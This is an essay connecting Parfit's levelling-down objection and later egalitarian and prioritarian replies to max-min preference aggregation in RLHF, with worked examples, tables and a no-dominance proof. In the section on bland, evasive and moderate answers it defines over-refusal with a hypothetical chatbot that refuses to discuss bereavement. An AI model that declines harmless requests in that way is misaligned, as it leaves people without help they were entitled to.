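# The levelling-down problem when alignment optimises for the worst-off preference group

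## Preference groups and the max-min objective

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people disagree. One family of training methods handles this by sorting people into groups with similar preferences, then training the model to do as well as it can for the group it serves worst. This is called a max-min objective because it maximises the minimum across groups. It is appealing where ordinary training neglects minorities. The worry is that a model trained this way might drift towards answers that no group objects to but no group much wants, until it serves every group worse than it could have.

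Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"). Another wants a secular reply, such as "Remember that healing takes time". Suppose the model instead says that it is sorry and that everyone copes with loss in their own way. This reply offends neither group but also gives neither what it wanted. The question is whether and when a max-min rule would lead a model to give this third reply.

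### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard alignment method, has three steps. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes all three and changes the last two.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good examples of the task, such as well-written replies to instructions. The result is the starting policy π₀, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

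Next, the developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one each person prefers. A second model, the reward model, learns to turn these choices into a number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

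The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is one, and 88% when the gap is two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In the third step the developer trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began:

choose π to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

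E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that the policy π gives. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved by averaging, over those same answers, the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the best solution when nothing else restricts the policy. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With β = 1, a reward advantage of one multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a small difference in reward can almost entirely determine which answer the model gives.

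### What one pooled reward does to a minority

The recipe does not use information about who made which choice. A preference group is a set of people whose preferences over model answers a method treats as alike. Researchers may label the groups in advance, such as by country or age, or infer them from patterns in the ratings. The division matters because a model can fit the whole population well and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two figures. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is still correct. Finer groups expose errors like this one, but each group then contains fewer people, which makes the estimates noisier.

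Chakraborty and colleagues work out what a single reward model learns from everybody's choices at once. It settles on the average of the groups' choice probabilities, with each group weighted by its share η of the data:

p(A over B) = η₁ · p₁(A over B) + η₂ · p₂(A over B) + …

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer B to A just as often. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward advantage for A of about 1.05. The effect on the minority depends on the third step. If both answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained policy gives A 74% of the time and B, the minority's preferred answer, 26% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are roughly 35,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives B.

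The milder case agrees with a more general result. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that if each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features, pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each query and copying that rater's choice. But when they calculated the outcome using preferences fitted to the choices of 2,387 real annotators, pooled training left some of them worse off than a coin toss between the two answers would have.

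In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues found the same tilt in trained reward models. They had GPT-4 simulate raters from two groups, one wanting answers an elementary-school student could easily understand and the other wanting answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. They varied the ratio between the groups and checked how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

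| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model predicts the minority's preference less accurately than guessing, which would score 0.5. Most of the loss in minority accuracy has already occurred at 2:1, and majority accuracy doesn't improve beyond that ratio. An average over users would hide this, because overall accuracy weighted by group size is still about 0.69 at 10:1.

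Those raters were simulations with nearly opposite tastes, and the models are old, but the same pattern appears in a newer one. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on Qwen3-4B, again with simulated users. On Personal-LLM, a benchmark where the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences fewest others share, accuracy was 56.67% for the minority and 87.88% for the majority. On DSP, where the minority holds one of three rare tastes in style, the figures were 31.47% and 78.76%.

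"The majority wins" is only an approximation. Halpern and colleagues explain that a pooled reward, given unlimited data and free to score every answer separately, ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. A majority's favourite can lose on that measure. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two people out of five rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins seven pairwise comparisons to blue's six, partly because nobody ranks red last. Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how pooled training gives too little weight to a minority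 of low-income students who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

The Borda result complicates the charge that max-min training produces dull models. Halpern and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism that Borda scoring can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Ordinary training may therefore already lean towards inoffensive answers. A bland max-min model counts against the max-min rule only if a pooled model trained on the same data is less bland.

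### The max-min objective

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the pooled reward with a separate reward for each group. Write S₁(π) for the first group's score, meaning the average reward that the first group's reward model gives to the policy's answers, and so on up to Sₙ(π). The max-min objective is then:

choose π to maximise min[S₁(π), S₂(π), …, Sₙ(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Under the max-min objective, a designer takes the score of the group that each policy serves worst, subtracts the usual penalty for moving away from π₀, and chooses the policy with the highest result. Leaving the penalty aside, Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the best achievable minimum as a floor, the highest level of welfare that a designer can guarantee to everyone at once.

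The formula no longer contains the group shares η. Suppose that each of two groups gives its own favourite answer a score of 1 and the other group's favourite a score of 0. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy gives each answer half the time, whether the smaller group makes up half the population or a twentieth of it. Ignoring group size protects minorities, but it also makes the result depend heavily on how the researchers drew the groups, since a small set of people with unusual tastes can steer the training of the whole model if the researchers count them as a separate group.

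Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Under this rule, for which they cite the economist Amartya Sen, a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual. The training objective uses groups instead of individuals, so a group's average can be high while some members fare badly. It also relies on learned rewards, which may not match how well the model serves anyone.

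### Dominated policies

A model can leave every group worse off only relative to some alternative. One policy strictly dominates another if it is better for every group, and weakly dominates it if it is better for some group and worse for none. The invented scores below are for four policies that a developer might be able to train for the message about loss.

| Policy | Religious group | Secular group | Lowest score |
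|---|---|---|---|
| A: affirms the user's faith | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B: talks about grief and time, and asks whether faith is a comfort | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: like B, with an aside that irritates only secular users | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D: offers noncommittal sympathy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B strictly dominates D. It dominates C only weakly, because religious users like the two equally well. A does not dominate D, since secular users prefer D. Levelling down, the target of an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit, means making some or all groups worse off while making no group better off. Going from B to D would be levelling down. Going from A to D would not, because secular users gain two points, although religious users lose five. One may still object that the loss far outweighs the gain, but that is a different objection from Parfit's.

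Dominance is a demanding standard in practice. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms no one a Pareto improvement, and Zhao and colleagues make it the goal of their training method. Each group's score here is the reward model's accuracy for that group. On Personal-LLM, their method raises accuracy from 56.67% to 75.00% for the minority and from 87.88% to 91.06% for the majority, so it strictly dominates the ordinary reward model. Part of the gain comes from extra information, because the method also learns a representation of each user. On DSP, it raises minority accuracy by 43 points, while majority accuracy slips from 78.76% to 78.72%. That 0.04-point drop rules out even weak dominance, although few people would hesitate to choose the new method.

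Pooled training doesn't guarantee that a reward model will respect unanimous preferences either. Halpern and colleagues review a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in fixed features can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The model must fit all the comparisons with the same parameters, so improving the fit on other pairs can make it misrank the pair on which everyone agrees.

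### Bland, evasive and moderate answers

The noncommittal reply about loss is bland because it avoids content that any group would dislike, and so lacks what each group values most, but it does attempt the task. An evasive answer instead declines a harmless request or talks around it, as a chatbot would if it answered the same message by saying that it cannot discuss bereavement. Declining harmless requests, openly or by evasion, is called over-refusal. A model can be bland without over-refusing, or over-refuse without being bland, so evidence that a training method produces refusals is not by itself evidence that it produces blandness.

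A moderate answer is not necessarily bland or dominated. Policy B in the table takes a middle course, but it has content of its own and both groups like it fairly well. A bland answer is not necessarily dominated either, because dominance depends on how the groups score an answer rather than on what it contains. If every alternative to a bland answer is worse for at least one group, nothing dominates it.

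Whether a middling answer is moderate or bland depends on what people want, which is hard to tell from the answer's wording. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, respondents chose among four answers: two from opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional against secular, one balanced answer, and one default answer from a language model. When default picks were excluded, respondents' average positions clustered around the balanced middle, although a substantial share in every country sat clearly to one side. So a balanced answer may often be what people would choose. But the averages could exaggerate this, since a person who picks the traditional answer half the time and the secular answer the other half also lands in the middle without ever choosing a balanced answer.

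## Parfit's levelling-down objection and the replies to it

Parfit directed the levelling-down objection at one belief about equality, which many people who want to help the worst-off do not hold. To isolate that belief, *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) compares imaginary outcomes for a fixed set of people, with a number for how well off each person is. Each unit is the same amount of benefit at every level, so rising from 9 to 10 does someone as much good as rising from 99 to 100. The numbers therefore measure wellbeing rather than money, since extra money usually does more good to the poor. Parfit also assumes that nobody in the examples deserves more than anyone else or has a prior claim to the goods.

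### Telic and deontic egalitarianism

Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Inequality can also have bad effects, such as conflict or damaged self-respect, but someone who objects only to those effects is not a telic egalitarian. Parfit separates the two attitudes with a case called the Divided World. Half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither half knows that the other exists. Either one half has a wellbeing level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone has a level of 145. Average wellbeing is higher in the unequal world, and the inequality there has no effects. Anyone who still thinks the unequal world is worse because of its inequality must think that inequality is bad in itself.

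A telic egalitarian can value other things besides equality. Most people with egalitarian sympathies are pluralists, who want people to be better off as well as more equal. A pluralist can prefer a world with half the people at a welfare level of 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, despite the slight inequality.

Deontic egalitarians think that people should sometimes aim for equality for reasons other than making the outcome better, usually fairness. An institution that benefits some people, for example, may wrong the others by leaving them out. On this view, the injustice lies in how somebody produced the inequality, so there is none where nobody did wrong. A telic egalitarian may think it bad that some people are born healthier than others, while a deontic egalitarian may see nothing to regret unless someone could have prevented it. Deontic egalitarians also have no complaint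 about the Divided World.

### The objection step by step

The levelling-down objection is an argument against the telic view:

1. Suppose that inequality is bad in itself.
2. Then removing inequality makes an outcome better in at least one respect, however the removal comes about.
3. Some ways of removing inequality harm the better-off and help nobody.
4. So a change that harms some people and helps nobody can be better in one respect.
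5. That is implausible.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Suppose one person is at 10 and another is at 5. If a disaster lowers the first person to 5, nobody gains, but the inequality disappears, so a telic egalitarian must regard the change as good in one way. The same is true if a worse disaster lowers both people to 4, even though the person who was already worse off also loses. In the terms introduced earlier, (10, 5) weakly dominates (5, 5) and strictly dominates (4, 4).

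In Parfit's example, the telic view implies that destroying the eyes of the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for the blind. He contrasts this with a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin, which he is inclined to think justified because the twin gains sight. So the objection does not count against taking from the better-off to give to the worse-off.

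### Better in one respect and better overall

The obvious reply is that no sensible egalitarian would choose (5, 5). An outcome is better in one respect if at least one consideration favours it, and better all things considered if it is better once all considerations are weighed. A medicine that cures a headache but ruins the liver is better than no medicine in only one respect. Similarly, a pluralist can say that (5, 5) is better in being more equal, but that the loss of five units matters more.

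Parfit calls egalitarians Moderate if they think levelling down never makes an outcome better overall, and Strong if they think it sometimes does. He answers the common suspicion that the Moderate position is trivial by showing that equality can outweigh a gain in total welfare when somebody is made worse off. If inequality grows without harming anyone, a large loss of equality always comes with a large gain to somebody. A Moderate can therefore welcome a move from (100, 100) to (100, 200) and still reject a move from (100, 100) to (70, 200), although the latter raises the total by 70.

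Parfit (2012) explains in *Another Defence of the Priority View* why this does not rescue Moderates from the objection. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse. Someone who judges a murder to be wrong, but thinks that the victim's red hair counted slightly in its favour, has reached the correct verdict through mistaken reasoning. Step 5 of the objection is likewise about reasons. Parfit finds it hard to believe that universal blindness would have anything to be said for it, even something that other considerations easily outweigh.

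A Moderate and a critic of equality can agree that (10, 5) is better than (5, 5) and still disagree about levelling down. Their disagreement is unusual for this literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, philosophers in the neighbouring debate about priority for the worse-off have mostly argued over which outcomes are better than others.

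In both papers Parfit says that the objection has great force but is not decisive. He allows that it isn't absurd to think that equal misery would be in one way better. Whether the objection succeeds then depends on how implausible step 5 seems, and why.

### The person-affecting principle

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the appeal of step 5 to what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation cannot be worse, or better, than another if there is no one for whom it is worse, or better. Parfit calls it the person-affecting view. To support the objection, the principle must mean that nothing is worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody in some respect. If that is true, telic egalitarianism is false, because (10, 5) is not worse than (5, 5) for anyone, so its inequality cannot make it worse in any respect.

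Temkin thinks the principle has counterexamples, including one from Parfit's earlier work on future generations. Suppose a generation can either have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Children conceived later would be different people, so those born into the depleted world cannot say that conservation would have been better for them, because they would never have existed. The parents do better by using up the resources. Depletion is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse policy.

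A defender could limit the principle to cases in which the same people exist either way. Temkin therefore adds a case with a fixed population, an afterlife in which saints are at 8 and sinners at 2, as each group deserves. If the sinners rise to 9, nobody is worse off, but many people would see something bad in mass murderers faring better than saints.

The philosopher John Broome replies that the change is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for a person even if they never notice it. Temkin responds by imagining a world that contains only sinners, who fare better than they would have deserved to as saints. Any injustice in this, he argues, can hardly be bad for them. Broome agrees that it isn't bad for them, but he sees no injustice here, because he thinks desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin answers that most people also have views about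 absolute desert, such as that the innocent should not be punished.

Egalitarians could argue, much as Broome does, that inequality is always bad for those who have less. Parfit finds this hard to believe, because it implies that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, a catastrophe in America would have made Europeans better off by reducing inequality, even though they knew nothing about it. Temkin points out that if egalitarians can claim that equality is good for people, defenders of any other ideal can claim the same for theirs, and the person-affecting principle no longer rules anything out.

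Parfit concedes some ground to Temkin. *Equality or Priority?*, a longer version of the 1997 paper, considers whether it would have been better if Hitler had suffered for what he did, unknown to anyone else. Parfit thinks not, because he doubts that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. He suspects that "it would have been better for no one" would not have been reason enough, so the case still counts somewhat against the person-affecting principle.

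Parfit denies that his objection needs the principle. Someone can believe that keeping a promise makes an outcome better even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in a misfortune that makes everyone equally badly off. Temkin replies that, without the principle, critics are merely denying what egalitarians assert. That seems too harsh, because testing a theory against a case is a normal way to argue, and Temkin does it himself with the saints and sinners. But such a test has little force against someone who judges the case differently, as Temkin does. He accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is.

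In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) tries to get past this standoff with an argument that compares three worlds to establish which outcomes are better overall.

| World | Who exists | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One million people at 101 | 101 million | 101 |
| A+ | The same million at 102, and another million at 1 | 103 million | 51.5 |
| B | The same two million as in A+, all at 50 | 100 million | 50 |

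Huemer argues that A+ is better than A. The first million people are better off in A+, and the second million have lives that are just worth living, so everyone who would exist in either world has reason to prefer A+. He also argues that A is better than B, because A has higher total and average wellbeing and neither world contains any inequality. Huemer assumes that "better than" is transitive, so A+ is also better than B. But A+ and B contain the same people, and B is perfectly equal with only 3% less total wellbeing. An egalitarian who thinks equality is worth that loss must reject one of the steps.

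Huemer's first step assumes less than the levelling-down objection in two ways. It concerns a comparison in which the more equal world is worse for the disadvantaged too, and it leaves open whether that world is better in some respect. The argument's weak point is its use of world A, where half the people do not exist. Huemer defends the controversial view that non-existence is equivalent to a wellbeing of zero. The conclusion is also hard to accept, since it implies that a world with half its people at a wellbeing of 102 and half at 1 is better than one with the same people all at 50. Huemer replies that intuitions in favour of equality vary with people's politics, whereas his premises appeal to people of all political views.

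### The Priority View

If the levelling-down objection succeeds, someone who wants to redistribute needs another reason to do so. Parfit suggests the Priority View, or prioritarianism, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Being worse off here means being at a low absolute level. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at 5 matters just as much whether everyone else is at 10 or at 5.

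A simple way to make this exact is to convert each person's wellbeing into moral value with a function that always rises but at a slowing rate, such as the square root, and then add up the results.

| Outcome | Total wellbeing | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 15 | 5.40 |
| (9, 6) | 15 | 5.45 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4.00 |

Moving one unit from the better-off person to the worse-off person raises the sum from 5.40 to 5.45. Levelling down always lowers the sum, because someone loses and no one gains. The formula gives no weight to equality itself, so a prioritarian who accepts it has no reason to see anything good in levelling down to (5, 5). The priority given to the worse-off is also not absolute, since a large enough gain for the better-off can outweigh a loss for the worse-off. A max-min rule never allows this.

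The Priority View leaves open how much extra weight the worse-off should get. In the Divided World, if we add up the square roots of people's welfare levels, inequality comes out slightly better, with 24.14 for a pair of people at 100 and 200 against 24.08 for a pair at 145. If we use logarithms instead, which give more priority to the worse-off, equality comes out better. So a prioritarian can agree with the telic egalitarian that equality is better in the Divided World, but only if they give the worse-off enough weight.

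Temkin thinks the Priority View is plausible but denies that it is a form of egalitarianism. If two people go from (20, 10) to (2000, 1000), a prioritarian sees only improvement, while an egalitarian notices that the gap has grown from 10 to 1000. Parfit largely agrees, and thinks the Priority View escapes the objection because it gives no weight to such gaps.

### Whether the Priority View escapes

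Persson (2011), in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare*, maintains that the Priority View does not escape the levelling-down objection, although he doesn't consider the objection serious for either that view or egalitarianism. His earlier argument, which Weber (2014) quotes in *Prioritarianism*, concerns the average moral value of a unit of wellbeing. The units that the better-off lose in levelling down matter least, so the average value of the remaining units rises. If the moral value of each person's wellbeing is its square root, the average rises from 0.36 when two people have 10 and 5 units to 0.45 when both have 5 and 0.50 when both have 4. By this measure, levelling down improves something even on the Priority View.

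Porter (2011, *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*) and Weber both reply that prioritarians have no reason to care about this average, because they care about total moral value, which levelling down reduces. Weber remarks that a population's average height might also be greater after levelling down, which wouldn't trouble anyone who doesn't value height. The reply seems right, because prioritarians don't claim that a high average is good, whereas telic egalitarians do claim that equality is good, so (5, 5) scores better on something they value.

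Persson's other complaint is harder to dismiss. Suppose 100 units of wellbeing can be divided among any number of people. Ten people at 10 give a sum of square roots of about 32, while a hundred people at 1 give 100. A prioritarian who applies the formula to populations of any size must therefore prefer to spread wellbeing as thinly as possible. This result is unattractive, although it is not levelling down, because the two populations differ in size.

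A prioritarian would use the same feature of the formula to answer Huemer, whose argument also counts against the Priority View. Two million people at 50 have a higher sum of square roots than one million at 101, so the prioritarian can deny that A is better than B. Huemer objects that this reply assumes the view under attack. Prioritarians could avoid Persson's complaint by applying the formula only to fixed populations, but they would then need another reason to reject Huemer's second step.

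*Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown 2003) also questions the objection's role in the debate, by asking what "better in one respect" means. On Brown's analysis, as Weber simplifies it, one outcome is better than another in some respect if a difference in that respect alone would make it better overall. If two outcomes have the same total wellbeing and differ only in how equally people share it, the sum of the square roots is higher for the more equal one. For example, it is 5.48 for (7.5, 7.5) and 5.40 for (10, 5). So by Brown's test a prioritarian must agree that (5, 5) is better than (10, 5) in respect of equality. Weber replies that this is not a problem for prioritarians, because they do not value equality for itself.

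Weber does find one way a prioritarian can mistakenly approve of levelling down. Suppose the prioritarian multiplies the whole of a gain or loss by a weight that depends on the person's starting level. If someone rises from 5 to 10 and then falls back to 5, the gain gets the heavy weight for 5 and the loss gets the lighter weight for 10. The two changes together then count as an improvement, even though the person is back where they began. Weber constructs two successive changes that each count as an improvement by this method but end in a levelled-down outcome. The mistake disappears if each unit of a gain or loss has its own weight, as it does in the sum of square roots.

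Temkin reports another of Persson's arguments, about why people prefer priority to equality. Prioritarians think that giving one unit to a person at 5 would improve the outcome more than giving one unit to a person at 10, although the benefit is the same size. They therefore already accept that the goodness of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit, so they can't reject equality on the ground that only benefits to people count. This is a fair point against prioritarians who rely on the person-affecting principle, but Parfit does not rely on it.

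Buchak's *Relative Priority* makes the line between the two views harder to draw. On this view, the good of the relatively worse-off weighs more because they are relatively worse off, but inequality is not bad in itself. One simple version counts the worse-off person's wellbeing twice, which gives 20 for (10, 5) and 15 for (5, 5). Levelling down therefore makes things worse, as it does on the Priority View. But the same score is also three times the average minus half the gap between the two people, which seems to penalise inequality directly. The two formulas always give the same ranking, so whether the objection applies depends on which formula states the reasons for that ranking.

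### Reasons for equality that are not telic

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the best case for equality fits neither of Parfit's categories, telic or deontic. Inequality stigmatises some people as inferior, gives others power over them, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and damages fellowship. The view is not deontic, because it counts these effects as reasons to think inequality bad even where nobody has acted unjustly. It isn't telic in Parfit's sense either, because it holds that inequality is bad for what it does to the relations between people. In the Divided World, where the two halves have no relations, O'Neill sees no egalitarian reason to prefer that everyone be at 145.

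An egalitarian of this kind can find something good in some levelling down. Suppose that (150, 100) describes a rich society with a servile lower class, and (99, 99) a slightly poorer one without classes. Everyone is worse off overall at 99, even counting the gains in self-respect, but some people do have more self-respect. The change is better for them in that respect, so judging it better in one respect is consistent even with the person-affecting principle. O'Neill thinks nearly all real cases are like this. Where nobody gains in any respect, he claims instead that equal relations have an impersonal value, which a defender of the principle would reject.

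O'Neill also denies that deontic egalitarians escape the objection. If people have a duty to promote equality, they may have a reason to level down, which seems as strange as judging the result good. Parfit had suggested that deontic egalitarians could avoid this by holding that the worse-off may have a claim that others raise them up, but no claim that others come down. O'Neill considers this view egalitarian only in a weak sense. It avoids the objection, but it gives no reason to reduce a gap when nobody can help those at the bottom.

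O'Neill's most extreme case is a society that changes from (150, 100), where one class dominates the other, to (75, 75), where two equally poor groups take turns oppressing each other. Nobody benefits in any way, and relations between people get worse. O'Neill agrees with Parfit that it would be absurd to see any improvement here, though a telic egalitarian must. He nevertheless concludes that the levelling-down objection has no independent force, because the belief that inequality is bad in itself was implausible from the start. Yet he also calls this case an additional reason to reject the telic view, which is all that Parfit's objection was meant to provide.

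## Whether the objection applies to a max-min rule

Parfit's objection is to the belief that equality is good in itself, and a max-min rule does not depend on that belief. The rule ranks outcomes only by the lowest group score and ignores the gap between groups. The lowest score is 5 in both (10, 5) and (5, 5), so the two outcomes tie. Lowering a better-off group's score either leaves the minimum unchanged or reduces it, so levelling down never moves an outcome up the ranking. Because the minimum is an absolute level, the rule avoids the objection for the same reason that Parfit thinks the Priority View does.

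Max-min training can look egalitarian because it often ends with equal scores. Suppose a developer can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's by the same amount, so the two always add up to 10. The highest possible minimum is then 5, at (5, 5). Equality is a by-product of maximising the minimum, since any move away from it leaves one group below 5. If the available outcomes are instead (12, 4), (9, 6) and (5, 5), the max-min choice is the unequal (9, 6). A parity constraint, which requires equal scores, would force the developer to choose (5, 5), although (9, 6) is better for both groups. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a similar complaint about fairness constraints in general, which can equalise benefits but cannot express how much benefit there is overall.

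### Why no policy beats the max-min choice for every group

Let π\* be a policy whose lowest group score is as high as any available policy can achieve. Suppose another available policy, π′, were better for every group.

1. Let g be the group that π′ serves worst, so that the lowest score of π′ is S_g(π′).
2. Since π′ is better for every group, S_g(π′) is higher than S_g(π\*).
3. S_g(π\*) is at least as high as the lowest score of π\*.
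4. So the lowest score of π′ is higher than the lowest score of π\*, which contradicts the choice of π\*.

Therefore, no available policy strictly dominates π\*. If a developer can train the model to give the bereaved user the substantive reply, which scores (6, 6), a max-min rule cannot select the noncommittal reply, which scores (4, 4).

The proof holds regardless of the groups' sizes or the shape of the trade-offs between them, and even if their scores are on different scales. Between (9, 4) and (5, 5), the max-min choice is (5, 5). If the second group's reward model gave scores twice as large, the outcomes would be (9, 8) and (5, 10), and the choice would switch to the first. A mismatch in scale can change which group's preferred policy is chosen, but the rejected policy is not better for both groups in either case.

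### Where the guarantee stops

The proof compares π\* only with available policies, meaning those the developer could have reached with the same model and information. A larger model, or one that knows more about each user, may serve every group better.

Training also rarely finds the exact optimum. Suppose it stops at (4.8, 4.8) when the best achievable minimum is 5. Another policy may then be better for both groups. It can raise the lowest score by at most 0.2, but the other group's gain has no such limit, because the policy that achieves 5 might score (20, 5).

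The KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy creates a more systematic gap. The penalty is the same whichever group is worst off, so subtracting it from every group's score before taking the minimum gives the same result. The proof therefore applies to the penalised scores. A policy further from the starting point than the chosen one may still be better for every group in unpenalised scores.

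Suppose a starting model gives the noncommittal reply 99% of the time and the substantive reply 1% of the time, and both groups score the noncommittal reply 4 and the substantive reply 6. With β = 1, the best max-min policy gives the substantive reply only about 7% of the time, and each group's average score is 4.14. Always giving the substantive reply would score 6 for both groups, but subtracting the penalty of 4.6 would leave 1.4, compared with 4.06 for the best policy after its own penalty. With β = 0.1, the trained model almost always gives the substantive reply.

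Both groups lose at β = 1, but the max-min rule isn't the cause. They prefer the substantive reply by the same margin, so ordinary pooled training with the same penalty would produce the same policy. The loss is also limited, because any policy that is better for every group must have a higher KL divergence from the starting policy, and it can raise the lowest score by at most β times the extra divergence. Otherwise it would have scored higher on the max-min objective.

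The proof also applies only to the quantity that the developer optimises. If learned rewards overrate vague answers, the policy with the highest minimum reward may serve every group badly. An objective that takes the minimum separately for each response does not optimise the lowest group average, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Ties and leximin

Even an exact optimum can waste benefits. Because (10, 5) and (5, 5) have the same minimum, a max-min rule gives a developer no reason to prefer the first. Training may then level down by indifference, settling on the second even though it is weakly dominated. Arneson, in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, describes a minimal fairness requirement under which people have a valid complaint if their situation could improve without making anyone else's worse. Choosing (5, 5) would breach that requirement.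 Arneson does not accept the reply that the improvement would increase inequality, and a defender of max-min could not give that reply anyway, because the rule attaches no value to equality.

The difference principle, the best-known max-min principle in political philosophy, runs into the same problem. John Rawls proposed it for the institutions of a society, and *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) points to three different verdicts on a tie. Rawls says that an equal distribution is preferable unless another would make both people better off, which favours (5, 5). His diagram treats (10, 5) and (5, 5) as equally just. But he also says that when society fully satisfies the principle, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which is true only if (10, 5) is better.

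Rawls's "lexical" version of the principle, also called leximin, gives the third verdict. It maximises the lowest score, then the second lowest among the outcomes that tie, and so on. The lowest scores in (10, 5) and (5, 5) are equal, and the next lowest are 10 and 5, so leximin selects (10, 5). Leximin never selects a weakly dominated policy. Suppose one policy is at least as good as another for every group and better for some. If each policy's scores are listed from lowest to highest, the better policy's score is at least as high at every position and higher at some. It is therefore ahead at the first position where the lists differ, so leximin ranks it higher.

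Rawls doubted that society would need the lexical version. He expected that if the better-off had a lot to gain, there would be some way to help the worse-off too. That is plausible for income, which a government can tax and redistribute, but satisfaction with a chatbot's answers is harder to transfer. If one group would score any answer 5, the max-min objective gives a developer no reason to improve answers for groups that already score them at least 5.

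A KL penalty turns this indifference into a preference against the improvement. Suppose that the starting policy scores (5, 5), and that training could raise the first group to 10 without affecting the second, at a KL divergence of 2. With β = 1, the penalised minimum would fall from 5 to 3, so the max-min objective favours the starting policy. An objective that averaged the two groups' scores would rise from 5 to 5.5 after the penalty and favour the change. Unlike in the earlier case, the max-min rule is therefore the reason the first group misses the gain, at least part of which ordinary training would have secured.

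Applying leximin to the penalised scores would not help, because the second group's penalised score would still fall from 5 to 3. A developer could instead set a fixed limit on KL divergence and apply leximin to the unpenalised scores of the policies within it. Both proofs would then hold for every policy within the limit. But measured scores seldom tie exactly, and leximin still ranks (5.01, 5.01) above (10, 5). A developer might therefore let the lowest score fall slightly below its best value in order to raise the next lowest.

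### Small gains at a large cost

Both max-min and leximin rank (5.1, 5.1) above (100, 5). The second group gains 0.1 and the first loses 94.9, or 949 units for every unit gained. This trade-off is very steep, but it is not levelling down, because the second group is better off. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of the two groups' values would reverse the ranking, because the sum is 12.2 for (100, 5) and only 4.5 for (5.1, 5.1).

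The no-domination proof does not rule out the bland answers that trade-offs between groups can produce. If detailed religious advice delights one group but slightly irritates the group with the lowest score, a max-min rule favours leaving the advice out, however much the first group values it. The resulting policy may be a poor compromise even if no available policy dominates it.

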